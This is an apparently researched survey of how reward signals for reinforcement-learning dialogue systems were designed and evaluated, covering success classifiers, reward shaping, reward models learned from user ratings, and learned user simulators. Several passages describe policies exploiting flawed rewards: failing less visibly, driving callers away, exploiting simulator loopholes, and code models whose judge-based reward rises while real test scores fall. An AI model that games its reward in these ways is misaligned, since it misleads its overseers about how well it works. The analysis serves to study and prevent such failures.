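Simulated users that are more forthcoming than people are still common. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that language models playing customers gave more specific information per turn than people role-playing the same tasks. Full disclosure can also be deliberate. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) trains a simulator by rewarding it for covering its whole task and penalising it for stopping early.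 The simulated user in *MultiVerse* (2026), by contrast, holds back certain details until asked about them directly.

Training on more reticent users would not be enough to correct the reward in the restaurant example. Suppose half the users have a price limit they mention only if asked, and a third of these get a suitable restaurant by luck. If the system doesn't ask about price, a dialogue succeeds with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3. A perfect classifier would output p = 0.67, but because this is above 0.5, the system would still receive the full 20 points every time. It would learn to ask only if the reward depended on the probability itself. With a reward of 20 × p, for example, a dialogue without the question would earn 13.3 points, and asking would be well worth the extra turn.

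People also differ from the simulated user in when and why they give up. In 2018, Su and colleagues plotted simulated and human dialogues by length and outcome. Most failed simulated dialogues ran to the limit of 30 turns, while failed dialogues with people could be any length because callers hung up when they lost patience. The simulated user's patience limit applied only when the system kept repeating itself, but people also gave up for other reasons, such as inconsistent answers.

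This difference could mislead a classifier that relies partly on length. If a caller hangs up in annoyance after four turns, the dialogue is as short as a typical simulated success. If the classifier judged it a success, the return would be 16 instead of −4, and the system would be rewarded for driving callers away. The good ratings in the live trial suggest that such mistakes did not dominate the training. But the trial included no policy trained with a reward based on length alone, so we can't tell how much the rest of the 617 numbers contributed with human callers.

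A similar problem is that human callers sometimes miss the system's mistakes. The simulated user can object as soon as the system mentions something that conflicts with its goal, so a dialogue without objections is good evidence of success in simulation but weaker evidence with human callers.

The 2015 paper reports the classifier's accuracy only on simulated dialogues, although measuring it on dialogues with people would have been the most direct test. The trial could have been used for this, since all the callers had set tasks. Objective success would have been a slightly unfair standard, because the classifier is supposed to ignore requests that callers forgot to make. A better standard would have been Jurčíček and colleagues' measure of whether the system supplied everything callers asked for.

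By 2018, Su and colleagues described the transfer to real users, which they had not yet been able to test, as a hope, and warned that people might behave very differently from the simulator. Despite its title, *Learning from Real Users* (2015) relied on paid subjects because, as a footnote acknowledges, the group had no service that would attract real users. This may make the argument about forgotten requests look stronger than it is, because a paid subject who forgets to ask for an address has no use for it, whereas a real user who doesn't ask for something may still need it.

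## Turn-by-turn rewards and transfer to new domains (2014–2015)

The success classifier of 2015 scored each dialogue only at the end, and its 617 features were specific to restaurants in Cambridge. In 2014 and 2015, researchers used simulated dialogues to look for rewards that signal progress during the conversation and for features that mean the same in any domain.

### Rewarding progress without changing the task

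Suppose a system asks for the area, understands the answer, asks for the area again and then finds the right restaurant. The dialogue succeeds after seven turns and has a return of 13. The pointless question lowers the return by one point, the same as each useful turn. The learner can discover that the question was pointless only by comparing many dialogues with and without it.

Adding a bonus for progress, an obvious remedy, can change which policy is best. If the system earned three points whenever the user confirmed a value, it would gain two points per confirmation after the turn penalty. A system that got the user to confirm the same value for 30 turns would then earn more than one that found a restaurant.

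Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. Their method, potential-based reward shaping, assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. When the dialogue moves from s to s′, the system receives an extra reward on top of the usual one:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential is zero once the dialogue has ended, two lines show that the best policy stays the same:

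Σₜ γᵗFₜ = Σₜ (γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗΦ(sₜ)) = −Φ(s₀)

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

In the first line, the system gains each potential when it enters a state and loses it when it leaves, so only the starting potential remains. The second line applies the same sum from state s onwards. Every act available in s loses the same amount, so the act with the highest Q also has the highest Q′.

For example, if γ is 1 and the potentials are 2, 5 and 9 in three successive states and 0 at the end, the extra rewards are +3, +4 and −9. They add up to −2 whatever the potentials in between are. But a system that wastes its first turn and stays at a potential of 2 receives 0 for that turn instead of +3, so the learner gets this information after one turn instead of at the end of the dialogue. Eck and colleagues later extended the result to POMDPs, where Φ depends on the belief state.

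### Inferring rewards from scored dialogues

El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2014), in *Task Completion Transfer Learning for Reward Inference*, used a similar formula to build the whole reward. They started with scored dialogues, such as ones rated by users, and estimated P(s), the expected final score from state s. The system receives γP(s′) − P(s) at each step except the first, where it receives γP(s′). Over a dialogue, these rewards add up to the discounted score expected from the final state.

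The final state of a dialogue may not reveal whether the system completed the task. The researchers' restaurant system tracked only whether the food, price and area slots were empty, filled or confirmed, so two dialogues can both end with three filled slots even though the system misheard the area in one of them. They give another example from an appointment-scheduling system, where some test users booked a time when they were supposed to be busy. Anyone without access to the users' calendars would have counted these bookings as successes.

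For the training dialogues, however, the researchers knew the goals. They therefore estimated Q twice. For Q₁, they split each ambiguous final state into one state for completed tasks and one for failures. For Q₀, they left the states as they were. The final reward includes the difference:

R(s, a, s′) = γP(s′) − P(s) + Q₁(s, a) − Q₀(s, a)

Some acts look better than they are when nobody can check the user's goal, and the correction lowers the reward for them. Calculating the correction requires labelled dialogues, but a system could then use it with real users because only the state and the act are needed to apply it.

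El Asri and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 simulated dialogues. Their simulated user was a Bayesian network rather than an agenda, and a formula replaced user ratings. The formula added 0.25 points for each correct slot and deducted 3 for each empty slot, 0.75 for each wrong one and 0.015 for each turn. They compared how the inferred rewards and the formula ranked dialogues, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The rewards reached 0.85 without the correction and 0.87 with it, but the higher figure required training on 1,300 dialogues, and the correction did not help with fewer than about 300.

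The formula left little room for improvement because an empty slot lowered the score by 3 points, and the state already showed which slots were empty, while the difference between a right and a wrong value was only 1 point. People might judge a wrong value more harshly if, for example, it sent them to the wrong part of town. El Asri and colleagues also left it to future work to compare a policy trained with the corrected reward with one trained without the correction.

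### Spreading the return over the turns

Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015), in *Reward Shaping with Recurrent Neural Networks for Speeding up On-Line Policy Learning*, objected that replacing the reward, as El Asri and colleagues did, also changes which policy is best. They kept the usual reward and used the output of a recurrent network as the potential. As with the success classifier, they trained the network on up to 18,000 dialogues with an agenda-based simulated user. The new network, however, produces a number rₜ after every turn, and training makes these numbers add up to the return R of the whole dialogue:

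loss = (R − Σₜ rₜ)²

A single dialogue doesn't determine how to divide the return among its turns. If a dialogue succeeds after five turns with a return of 15, the outputs 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 fit equally well, since both add up to 15. But the network has to fit thousands of dialogues with the same weights. Successful and failed dialogues often begin alike, so the network can't give their opening turns very different outputs. It has to account for the difference in return where the dialogues diverge, for instance when the user rejects a restaurant. Su illustrates this with a successful five-turn dialogue in which the output rises gradually and the shaping reward is higher once the system starts giving the contact details the user asked for.

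The researchers compared three types of recurrent network, each with a hidden layer of 100 numbers. The basic type recalculates its whole summary of the dialogue at every turn. During training, the error signal from the end of the dialogue can fade or explode on its way back to the early turns. Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks reduce this problem with a separate memory and learned gates that control what enters and leaves it. Gated recurrent units (GRUs) are simpler and have no separate memory. One of their gates, z, blends the old summary with a newly calculated candidate h̃ₜ:

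hₜ = z ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − z) ⊙ h̃ₜ

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Where z is close to 1, the old information passes to the next turn almost unchanged.

The predicted return was typically off by 5 to 7 points. Always guessing the average would have been off by at least 10 on the test set with equal numbers of successful and failed dialogues. The LSTM and GRU networks were slightly more accurate than the basic recurrent network in most tests. The GRU network did about as well with 1,000 training dialogues as with 18,000, so human annotators could conceivably provide enough labels without a simulated user.

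But accurate sums do not guarantee a useful potential. The ideal potential is the return still to come under the best policy. With that potential, Q′ would be zero for the best act and negative for every other, so the learner could recognise a mistake immediately. The network's outputs are shares of the total return, not forecasts of the return still to come. Su and colleagues therefore treated it as a hypothesis that these outputs would guide learning, and tested it in two experiments.

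In the first, policies learned from 1,000 dialogues with a simulated user at a 15% semantic error rate. The researchers tested them in 1,000 separate dialogues after every 50 training dialogues and averaged the results over ten policies. Policies with the GRU potential learned faster than those with only the usual reward for about the first 500 dialogues, after which the two performed about the same. Early in training, the GRU potential also beat a hand-written one by Ferreira and Lefèvre, which required knowledge of the user's task.

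The second experiment used callers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Three policies with the GRU potential and three without it each learned from 400 calls, starting from random behaviour. The policies with shaping again improved faster early in training. The researchers published learning curves but did not report how many calls shaping saved, and three policies per method is a small sample. Still, faster early learning means that the first callers encounter less random behaviour.

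Shaping is also less risky than a learned success classifier. A flaw in the simulated user can make a classifier reward the wrong outcomes, whereas a flawed potential may slow learning but does not change which policy is best. This holds only if the potential is zero at the end of every dialogue, and Su and colleagues do not mention how they handled the last turn. Because the shaping rewards cancel out, they cannot replace the final judgement. The network does not need the user's goal, but training still requires a way to decide whether the system gets its 20 points.

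Su and colleagues acknowledged that they could have used their simulated user to train a policy before it talked to people. They hoped reward networks could become largely independent of the domain, and so be useful in domains that have no simulated user. The network they tested still depended on its domain, because its 147 features included probabilities for particular slot values.

### Grading dialogues in another domain

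The classifier with 617 features has no feature for a laptop's battery life, and the weights it learned for Chinese food are of no use in dialogues about laptops. *Multi-domain dialogue success classifiers for policy training* (Vandyke et al., 2015) removed this dependence on the domain by changing the features and keeping the recurrent network.

They replaced the probabilities for each slot with a single number, the normalised entropy:

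η(s) = −Σᵥ p(v) · log p(v) / log |Vₛ|

Here p(v) is the probability that the user wants value v, and |Vₛ| is the number of possible values of slot s. The result is 0 if the system is certain and 1 if all values are equally likely. Dividing by log |Vₛ| puts slots with five values and slots with a hundred on the same scale. The table gives examples for an area slot with five values.

| Belief about the area | Normalised entropy |
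|---|---|
| All five areas 0.2 | 1.00 |
| North 0.5, south 0.3, the others about 0.07 each | 0.78 |
| North 0.9, the others 0.025 each | 0.29 |
| South 0.9, the others 0.025 each | 0.29 |

They also merged system acts that differed only in the slot. In the restaurant domain, request_area, request_pricerange and request_food become "request", and the acts for confirming a value and for choosing between two values are merged in the same way. Nine acts become three, which reduces the total from 20 to 14. The belief state shrinks from 575 numbers to 38, with room for up to six searchable slots; domains with fewer slots leave some of the 38 unused. The belief state, the 14 system acts, the 21 types of user act and the turn number make 74 features in total.

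Within the restaurant domain, the smaller set lost little: Su and colleagues found the classifier with 617 features only slightly more accurate.

Vandyke and colleagues trained policies for new domains using a classifier that had no training data from the new domain. They report only a small reduction in performance compared with using a classifier built for that domain. For cases where some dialogues from the new domain are available, they also investigated pooling them with dialogues from other domains to train one classifier, and adapting an existing classifier to the new data. They first trained policies with a simulated user, and found that the results carried over to paid subjects.

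The policy can also move between domains. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Domain-Independent Dialogue Policies via Ontology Parameterisation*, trained one on restaurant search and used it to sell laptops. It achieved 96.4% of the success rate of a policy trained on laptop dialogues. With a transferred policy and a transferred classifier, a developer could start training a system with people in a new domain without first building a simulated user for it.

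The drawback of this generality is that entropy measures how certain the system is, but not which value it is certain about. Suppose a caller asks for a restaurant in the north, and the tracker gives north a probability of 0.9. In the next turn the caller asks for something cheap, but the recogniser also picks up "south", and the tracker now gives south 0.9. The full belief state contains this switch, and a network could learn that such switches often precede failures. The entropy is 0.29 in both turns, the same as if the tracker had kept north at 0.9.

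Merging the acts hides other problems. Asking again for an area the system already has counts as the same "request" as asking for the price. A classifier with 617 features could also learn that users in Cambridge who want a rare type of food often don't find what they want. The smaller set excludes such local information because the classifier has to work in other domains.

The lost information matters most when a caller doesn't notice that the system has recommended a restaurant in the wrong area. If the caller objected, the objection would appear in both feature sets as a user act. Without an objection, a classifier with 74 features is less likely to detect the failure than one with 617.

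## Learning the reward from users' own answers (2016–2019)

The success classifier of 2015 could grade calls without any input from the callers, but all its training data came from a simulated user. Su and colleagues had doubts about relying on one, because a simulated user takes a lot of work to build, reproduces people's behaviour only roughly, and may produce calls quite different from those a system receives in service. In 2016 they therefore returned to callers' own ratings, which had led to unstable learning in 2011. This time they tried to use fewer ratings and to tolerate careless ones.

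The method trains the reward model and the policy together. After each call, a program compresses the dialogue into a fixed number of values, from which the reward model estimates the probability that the caller would report success. If the estimate is close to 0 or 1, the system uses it to set the reward. Otherwise it asks the caller, "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" The system then uses the answer to set the reward and adds it to the reward model's training data.

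The 2015 classifier estimated objective success, but the new model estimates the caller's answer, so it also learns to ignore mistakes that callers miss.

### Compressing a dialogue

The reward model compares dialogues by measuring the distance between them, so it needs the same number of values for a dialogue of three turns as for one of thirty. Su and colleagues started from the 74 domain-independent features of each turn. One LSTM network processes the turns in order and another processes them in reverse, which is possible because the call is already over. Each produces 32 numbers per turn. Together these form a list hₜ of 64 numbers, and the average over all T turns represents the dialogue:

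d = (1/T) · Σₜ hₜ

To train this encoder, the researchers added a decoder, another LSTM that reconstructs the features of every turn from d alone. Training minimises the squared difference between the original and reconstructed features, so d has to retain as much as possible of what happened in the dialogue. This requires no labels, and the researchers used 8,565 recorded calls by paid subjects.

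In 2018, Su and colleagues compared this with a representation that uses labels, the 32 numbers in the hidden layer of a success classifier trained on 1,000 simulated dialogues. They trained three policies with each representation for about 350 calls. Both versions passed 80% subjective success after roughly 200 calls. The labelled version was slightly ahead during learning, but the difference had disappeared after 300 calls, so they continued with the unlabelled version.

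They described the method as learning from scratch, without a simulated user or a labelled corpus. However, it still needs thousands of recordings, which came from earlier trials in the same restaurant domain. Developers of a new system would have no such recordings, but recordings from another domain might work because the 74 features do not depend on the domain.

### Deciding when to ask

The reward model is a Gaussian process, the same kind of method that the Cambridge systems used to estimate Q. It gives each dialogue a hidden score f(d), and the function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns this score into a probability of success between 0 and 1. The kernel specifies how closely the scores of two dialogues should be related:

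k(d, d′) = p² · exp(−‖d − d′‖² / 2l²) + σₙ² · δ(d, d′)

The first term is large for similar dialogues and shrinks with distance, to 61% of its maximum at l and about 1% at 3l. The constant p sets how widely the scores vary. The second term allows for careless ratings by giving every dialogue an independent offset. In this term, δ equals 1 if d and d′ are the same dialogue and 0 otherwise. (The published formula omits δ, but the researchers call the term white noise, which implies it.) If nine of ten nearly identical dialogues have good ratings and the tenth has a bad one, the offset can account for most of the difference, and the predicted rating for an eleventh such dialogue stays high. The program estimates p, l and σₙ from the ratings.

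The noise term cannot correct for a mistake that most callers make. If nine out of ten callers miss a certain kind of error, the model treats the tenth caller's answer as noise.

For a new dialogue, the Gaussian process supplies a mean μ and a variance σ² for the hidden score, and the probability of success is

P = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

The system asks the caller if

1 − λ ≤ P ≤ λ

λ starts at 1, so the system asks after every call. Over the first 50 calls, λ falls to 0.85 and then stays there, so the system asks only when P is between 0.15 and 0.85. For a dialogue with a mean score of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, P is 0.91 and the system doesn't ask. If the variance is 3 instead, because few of the rated dialogues resemble this one, P is only 0.77 and the system asks. For a dialogue unlike any rated so far, the mean is near 0 and P is near 0.5. The system therefore tends to ask about new kinds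 of dialogue, which is useful when the policy keeps changing.

### The trial with paid callers

Su and colleagues compared four sources of reward. They trained three policies with each source on calls from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The table shows the share of callers who reported success at two stages of training, with one standard error.

| Source of the reward | Calls 400–500 | Calls 500–850 |
|---|---|---|
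| Ratings that agree with objective success | 85.0 ± 2.1% | – |
| Classifier trained on simulated dialogues | 89.0 ± 1.8% | – |
| All ratings | 90.7 ± 1.7% | 87.1 ± 1.0% |
| Gaussian process | 91.7 ± 1.6% | 90.9 ± 0.9% |

At the first stage, the differences among the last three were not statistically significant. The agreement filter did worst, and it needed about 700 calls to get 500 usable ones. But scoring by callers' ratings put it at a disadvantage, because it trains partly on a different standard.

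The same applies to the classifier trained on simulated dialogues, which predicts objective success. The researchers had also trained it on only 1,000 dialogues, although 18,000 had given better results in 2015. Its 89.0% is therefore respectable for a reward that didn't require asking callers any questions. The Gaussian process scored 2.7 points higher, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 7, so the trial does not show that learning from callers beats learning from simulated labels.

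The researchers continued two of the systems to 850 calls, at which point the Gaussian process was significantly better than the raw ratings. They attributed this to the noise term. The 3.8-point difference has a 95% interval of about 1 to 6 if all the calls are independent. The interval widens to between −2 and 9 with the same 1% allowance for differences between policies as for the 2015 trial.

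The reduction in questions is much clearer. In 2,550 calls, the three systems with a Gaussian process asked users for an answer 454 times, or about 150 times each, while learning from raw ratings required an answer after every call. Asking fewer questions would matter even more with real users. The trial could not show how well the method works when people do not answer, because paid subjects have a reason to stay on the line.

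### Failures that look like successes

For the trial, callers rated their dialogues even when the reward model did not require a rating, so the researchers could check its predictions. In the remaining 2,096 calls, callers reported 1,892 successes and 204 failures. The model correctly identified almost all the successes but only 52% of the failures. Its overall accuracy was about 95%, compared with 90% for always predicting success.

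The model gave every failure it missed at least an 85% probability of success. Of the roughly 1,990 calls it classified as successes, about 98, or 5%, had failed. This error rate is consistent with good calibration, since a well-calibrated model with this threshold could be wrong up to 15% of the time. But the model still missed nearly half of all the failures.

Su and colleagues attributed the low figure to the small number of failures in the training data. Another reason may be that people hang up at any point, whereas simulated users continue a failing dialogue to the 30-turn limit. The researchers also plotted the numerical representation of each dialogue as a point on a map, with similar dialogues close together. When they trained the representation on simulated labels, simulated successes and failures formed two separate groups.

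Successful calls by people resembled the simulated successes. They were short, averaging under ten turns, and the two sides exchanged information clearly. But people's failures were far more varied. On the map of human calls, made with the unlabelled representation, failures of more than 15 turns lay close together, while others were scattered among the successes. An early hang-up may therefore lie next to a quick success, and the Gaussian process would then give the two calls similar scores because its kernel depends on distance.

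### What success is worth when failures go unnoticed

We can calculate how such mistakes affect the policy. Let s be the true share of successful dialogues and α the share of failures that the reward model counts as successes. If it never misses a success, the share of dialogues that appear successful is

s + α(1 − s) = α + (1 − α)s

The model caught 52% of failures, so α is 0.48. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time then appears to succeed 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.9 = 94.8% of the time. The inflated figure does little harm in itself. More importantly, every additional percentage point of true success adds only about half a point of apparent success. The expected return, with N now standing for the average number of turns, becomes

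20 × (0.48 + 0.52s) − N = 9.6 + 10.4s − N

Every policy receives the same 9.6 points, so they do not affect which policy is best. But success now adds 10.4 points instead of 20, while each turn still subtracts one. An extra question therefore has to raise the chance of success by almost 10 percentage points to be worthwhile, compared with 5 under accurate rewards.

The table compares a policy that checks the price range before recommending a restaurant with one that does not.

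| Policy | True success | Turns | True return | Return from the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the price | 92% | 7 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| Does not check | 85% | 6 | 11.0 | 12.4 |

The check is worth making, but the reward model gives a higher reward to the policy that omits it, even though the model evaluates both policies in the same way.

If the error rates are known and constant, developers can correct the reward using a formula from *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018). Here, the formula gives 20 points for a predicted success and about −18.5 for a predicted failure. A failed dialogue then earns 0.48 × 20 − 0.52 × 18.5, which averages zero, as it should. However, individual rewards vary more, so learning needs more data. In the paper's analysis of a form of Q-learning, the upper limit on the number of samples needed grows by a factor of 1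 / 0.52², or about 3.7.

### When errors preserve the ranking of policies

If the reward model also misses some successes and recognises only a share t of them, apparent success is α + (t − α)s. As long as t is greater than α and both are the same for every policy, these errors preserve the ranking of policies by success rate. They preserve the ranking by return only if the policies need the same number of turns or the developers rescale the reward.

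*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result for language models trained on automatic checks of their answers. In its mathematical model, the sign of t − α determines whether training raises or lowers accuracy, and its size mainly affects the speed. The researchers confirmed the turning point at zero by using artificially corrupted rewards to train a small model to write Python programs. The size of t − α matters less in this setting than in dialogue because there is no penalty for length. They note that the error rates may drift as the policy changes.

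Such a drift can reverse the ranking. The next table gives an invented example in which the reward model again recognises every success.

| Policy | True success | Failures counted as successes | Apparent success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 92% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 96% |

Policy B fails twice as often as policy A, but its failures are harder to detect. It might confidently recommend restaurants in the wrong area, while policy A's failures end in obvious confusion. The apparent failure rate is (1 − α)(1 − s), where s is the true success rate and α is the share of failures that users overlook. A policy can therefore lower it by failing less or by failing less visibly, and reinforcement learning favours both. The 2011 trial had already shown that α can depend on the policy, since callers overlooked more failures when the policy was better.

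No formula can correct the reward without some knowledge of how its errors arise. Wang and colleagues cite a proof by Everitt and colleagues that arbitrary errors in the reward can mislead any learner.

Experiments with code-writing language models in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) illustrate the difference between the two kinds of error. The researchers rewarded a model for passing tests and inverted some of the results at random. When they inverted all the results for a group of attempts at once, 20% noise lowered the average score by less than one percentage point and 30% by about two, although the margins of error allow larger losses. They then replaced the tests with another language model that predicted whether the code would pass. With the weaker of two judges, the reward kept rising while the score on real tests fell. The best test score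 with that judge was 0.704, compared with 0.871 with the stronger judge and 0.900 with accurate rewards. The cause is not certain, because these were single runs and the rewards and test scores came from different sets of problems.

Under the question rule of Su and colleagues, the system asks users about a new policy's dialogues if they are unlike the earlier ones. It does not ask about failures that closely resemble earlier successes, so the reward model's mistakes on those dialogues go uncorrected. Asking about a small random share of the confident cases would reveal such mistakes, though users would have to answer a few more questions.

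### Rewards from expert ratings of satisfaction

Other researchers used human judgements of how well the conversation went instead of whether it succeeded. *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning* (Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) used 200 calls from the public to the Pittsburgh bus line. Three experts had rated each of the 4,885 exchanges for interaction quality, from 1 (extremely unsatisfied) to 5 (satisfied), judging the call up to that point. The researchers trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to predict the middle of the three ratings from 16 features, none of which refers to the user's goal or to any slot. The features include the recogniser's confidence, the number of rejected utterances and whether the system has repeated a question.

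The predicted quality iq at the end of a dialogue with T turns determines the return:

R = 5 × (iq − 1) − T

The best rating is worth 20 points, the same as success in the usual reward, and the worst is worth none. Two of the published dialogues with paid callers differ by 1 point under the usual reward and by 16 under the new one. In the first, the system repeats its greeting, asks about the price range three times and finally recommends a restaurant. The dialogue counts as a success after seven turns, so its usual return is 13, but its predicted quality is 1, so its satisfaction-based return is −7. In the second, the system takes six turns and its quality is 4, which gives returns of 14 and 9.

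Ultes and colleagues first trained policies with the agenda-based simulated user in six domains, none of them about buses. Without recognition errors, the satisfaction reward usually led to about the same success rate as the usual reward. With noise, it sometimes did worse. At a 30% semantic error rate, success in the Cambridge restaurant domain was 76%, compared with 84% for the usual reward. Success rates differed significantly in four of the 18 comparisons, and the usual reward did better in all four. According to the researchers, this happens because a successful dialogue full of misunderstandings may be rated little better than a failed one, so success counts for less in noisy conditions.

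They then trained two policies with each type of reward on calls from paid subjects. The satisfaction reward produced about the same success rate as the agreement filter, with higher predicted quality and slightly higher ratings from the callers. The callers' ratings are more convincing evidence than the predicted quality, because the policy was trained to raise the latter. Using callers' own satisfaction ratings as the reward worked about equally well.

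The predictions were less accurate than they first appeared. Averaged over the five ratings, the classifier had predicted the correct rating 55% of the time, and 89% of its predictions were within one point. One point of quality is worth five turns, so errors of one point still matter. Ultes (2019) later found in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs* that the usual test put parts of the same call into both the training and the test data. When each call was kept entirely in one set, the two figures fell to 44% and 86%.

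Ultes replaced the classifier with a recurrent network that automatically learns how earlier turns affect the rating, and reached 54% and 94%. This follow-up was tested only in simulation, across five domains, and success rates were within about one point of those with the usual reward at every noise level. At a 30% error rate, dialogues were shorter, at 7.7 turns instead of 8.2.

### Rewards from recorded human dialogues

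A reward can also come from recordings of people doing the system's job, without any ratings. A network learns to distinguish these human dialogues from the system's own, and the system is rewarded for resembling the human ones. This is called adversarial learning because the network and the system work against each other.

*Adversarial Learning of Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models* (Liu and Lane, 2018) applied adversarial learning to restaurant search, with a reward network that scored each dialogue as a whole. After 6,000 dialogues with a simulated user fitted to data, success had risen by 7.4% over the initial policy, compared with 4.2% for a hand-designed reward. The method needed successful dialogues to start from, and 250 were too few for a clear improvement.

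Liu and Lane also identified an error that depends on the policy but goes in the opposite direction from the one in the table above. As the policy improves, it may produce good dialogues that look unlike the original examples, and the reward network discourages these by giving them low scores. To correct this, Liu and Lane let users report good dialogues 10% or 20% of the time and added these to the examples, which raised the success rate.

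Takanobu, Zhu and Huang (2019), in *Guided Dialog Policy Learning*, scored every turn instead of the whole dialogue. They used MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,000 conversations between people that covers seven domains, including hotels, restaurants and trains. Their reward network assigns a score f(s, a) to act a in state s, and training maximises

J = E_human[f(s, a)] − E_policy[f(s, a)]

The first term is the average score of the human acts and the second that of the system's acts. Training alternates between the two networks. The reward network learns to score human acts above the system's, then the policy learns to choose acts with higher scores, and so on. In each turn the system receives

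r = f(s, a) − log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability with which the policy chose the act. The second part rewards less likely acts, so the policy doesn't settle on a single way of responding too early.

The resulting policy completed 86.5% of its tasks with an agenda-based simulated user. The same learning algorithm reached only 59.1% with a hand-written reward, even though that reward had access to the user's goal. Giving the learned reward only at the end of each dialogue lowered success to 76.4%, so feedback during the conversation accounted for much of the benefit. *Why Guided Dialog Policy Learning performs well?* (2023) later examined the role of the method's adversarial part and proposed a way to estimate rewards without it.

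Takanobu and colleagues also had people compare 100 pairs of dialogues from these two policies. The judges thought the policy with the learned reward completed the task better in 59 pairs and worse in 10. However, they only read the dialogues, and the user in every one was simulated.

This reverses the 2015 arrangement, in which the system talked to people and the reward came from simulated dialogues. Although the reward here came from people, the policy still depended on how the simulated user behaved. When the researchers replaced the agenda-based user with a neural simulator trained on the recordings, success fell from 86.5% to 19.7%, and none of the other methods they tested with the neural simulator reached 19%. They blamed the simulator, which often gave unreasonable responses.

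## From hand-written rules to language models that play the user (2016–2026)

The neural simulator that Takanobu and colleagues' policy performed poorly with was one of several attempts to replace the agenda's hand-written rules with behaviour learned from data. Researchers later used neural networks for more of the user's role, and eventually large language models for all of it. The simulated users sounded increasingly human, but were less certain to pursue the goal used to label their dialogues.

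### Simulators learned from recorded conversations

In 2016, user simulators still relied mostly on hand-written rules. Li, Lipton and colleagues (2016) released an open simulator of users booking cinema tickets, described in *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues*. An agenda selects the user's dialogue acts, and templates turn them into sentences. Where no template fits, a network trained on 280 annotated conversations writes the sentence. A dialogue succeeds if the system books the right tickets and answers all the user's questions within the turn limit.

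Some user goals have no solution in the film database. If the system correctly reports this, Li and colleagues still count the dialogue as a failure because nobody booked a ticket. They say this hardly affects comparisons between learning algorithms. But a reward model trained on such labels would learn to penalise the system for truthfully reporting that nothing matches.

Li and colleagues also considered learning the user's choice of acts from data, but warned that a policy can learn to exploit a learned simulator's errors and loopholes. It can then turn false dialogues into "successes" and look much better than it is. For example, if a learned user stated its whole goal whenever the system repeated its greeting, a policy would learn to greet everyone twice. The labels would be correct for those simulated dialogues, but the trick would not work on people.

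Two years later, Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues took that risk in *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018). Their simulator learned what to say and how to say it from 1,609 conversations between people and a restaurant system. A program still draws the goal. After each system turn, it lists the system's acts, the user's unanswered questions, the constraints the system has misunderstood and the constraints in the goal. One recurrent network processes these lists for all the turns so far, and another writes the reply word by word, with placeholders for values such as "north".

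Training required the user's goal at every turn, which the recordings did not provide directly. In one conversation, a person asks for Eritrean food in the south, learns that there is none, switches to Spanish food and finally mentions a low price. The final goal specifies Spanish food, so it is wrong for the first half of the conversation. The corpus also lists the constraints mentioned so far, but "cheap" enters that list only when the person says it. A network trained on the list would learn to mention a constraint when it appeared there, and nobody could supply that cue once the network was in use. Kreyssig and colleagues therefore worked backwards from the last turn, copying each constraint into the earlier turns unless the person had wanted a different value at that point. In the corrected version, the person wants somewhere cheap from the start, and wants Eritrean food until learning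 that there is none.

The researchers trained five policies on the new simulator and five on an agenda-based one, using 4,000 dialogues per policy. They tested all ten on both simulators, then chose two from each group for calls with paid subjects, with 250 calls per policy.

| Training simulator | Success on learned simulator | Success on agenda-based simulator | Success reported by callers |
|---|---|---|---|
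| Learned | 96.6% | 94.0% | 91.8% and 93.4% |
| Agenda-based | 45.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% and 88.5% |

The policies trained with the learned simulator did better with people, but the evidence is weak: the difference was 3.4 percentage points when the calls are pooled, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 7. Tests with the learned simulator also greatly underestimated how well policies trained with the other simulator would do with people. One of these policies succeeded in 71.5% of dialogues with the learned simulator and 90.0% of calls with people, although the callers judged success themselves and had easier tasks, all of which had a solution.

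Policies trained with the learned simulator succeeded in 97.3% of dialogues with the agenda-based user after 1,000 training dialogues, but in 94.0% after 4,000. The success rate fell in all five training runs. Kreyssig and colleagues suspected that the policies had begun to exploit the learned simulator's shortcomings, as Li and colleagues had warned could happen. The policy that callers rated highest had trained on only 1,000 dialogues.

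The label still came from the final goal, but the conversation reflected that goal less reliably. An agenda keeps an unstated constraint on the stack until the simulated user states it. A network that generates likely sentences may never mention the constraint, and the system is then marked as failing to meet a requirement it never received. Kreyssig and colleagues guarded against one such case by resampling any reply that failed to mention a newly changed goal.

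### Realistic dialogues and useful training

A larger comparison favoured agenda-based users. In *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019) built six simulated users for restaurant search and trained a dialogue system on each. Three users followed an agenda, and three had learned their behaviour from 1,310 recorded conversations. The users produced sentences from templates, by retrieving them from the recordings, or with a neural network.

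Volunteers read simulated dialogues and rated the simulated users. The researchers then ran every system with every simulated user, and had 100 paid subjects try each system and report whether it had solved their task. A partial solution counted as half a success.

| Simulated user in training | Readers' overall rating | Success with its own simulated user | Average success with all six | Tasks solved for people |
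|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, templates | 4.50 | 98.3% | 82.0% | 81.4% |
| Agenda, retrieved sentences | 3.74 | 92.5% | 93.5% | 90.6% |
| Agenda, generated sentences | 3.36 | 98.0% | 88.2% | 90.4% |
| Learned, templates | 4.74 | 97.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| Learned, retrieved sentences | 4.01 | 96.5% | 57.3% | 82.3% |
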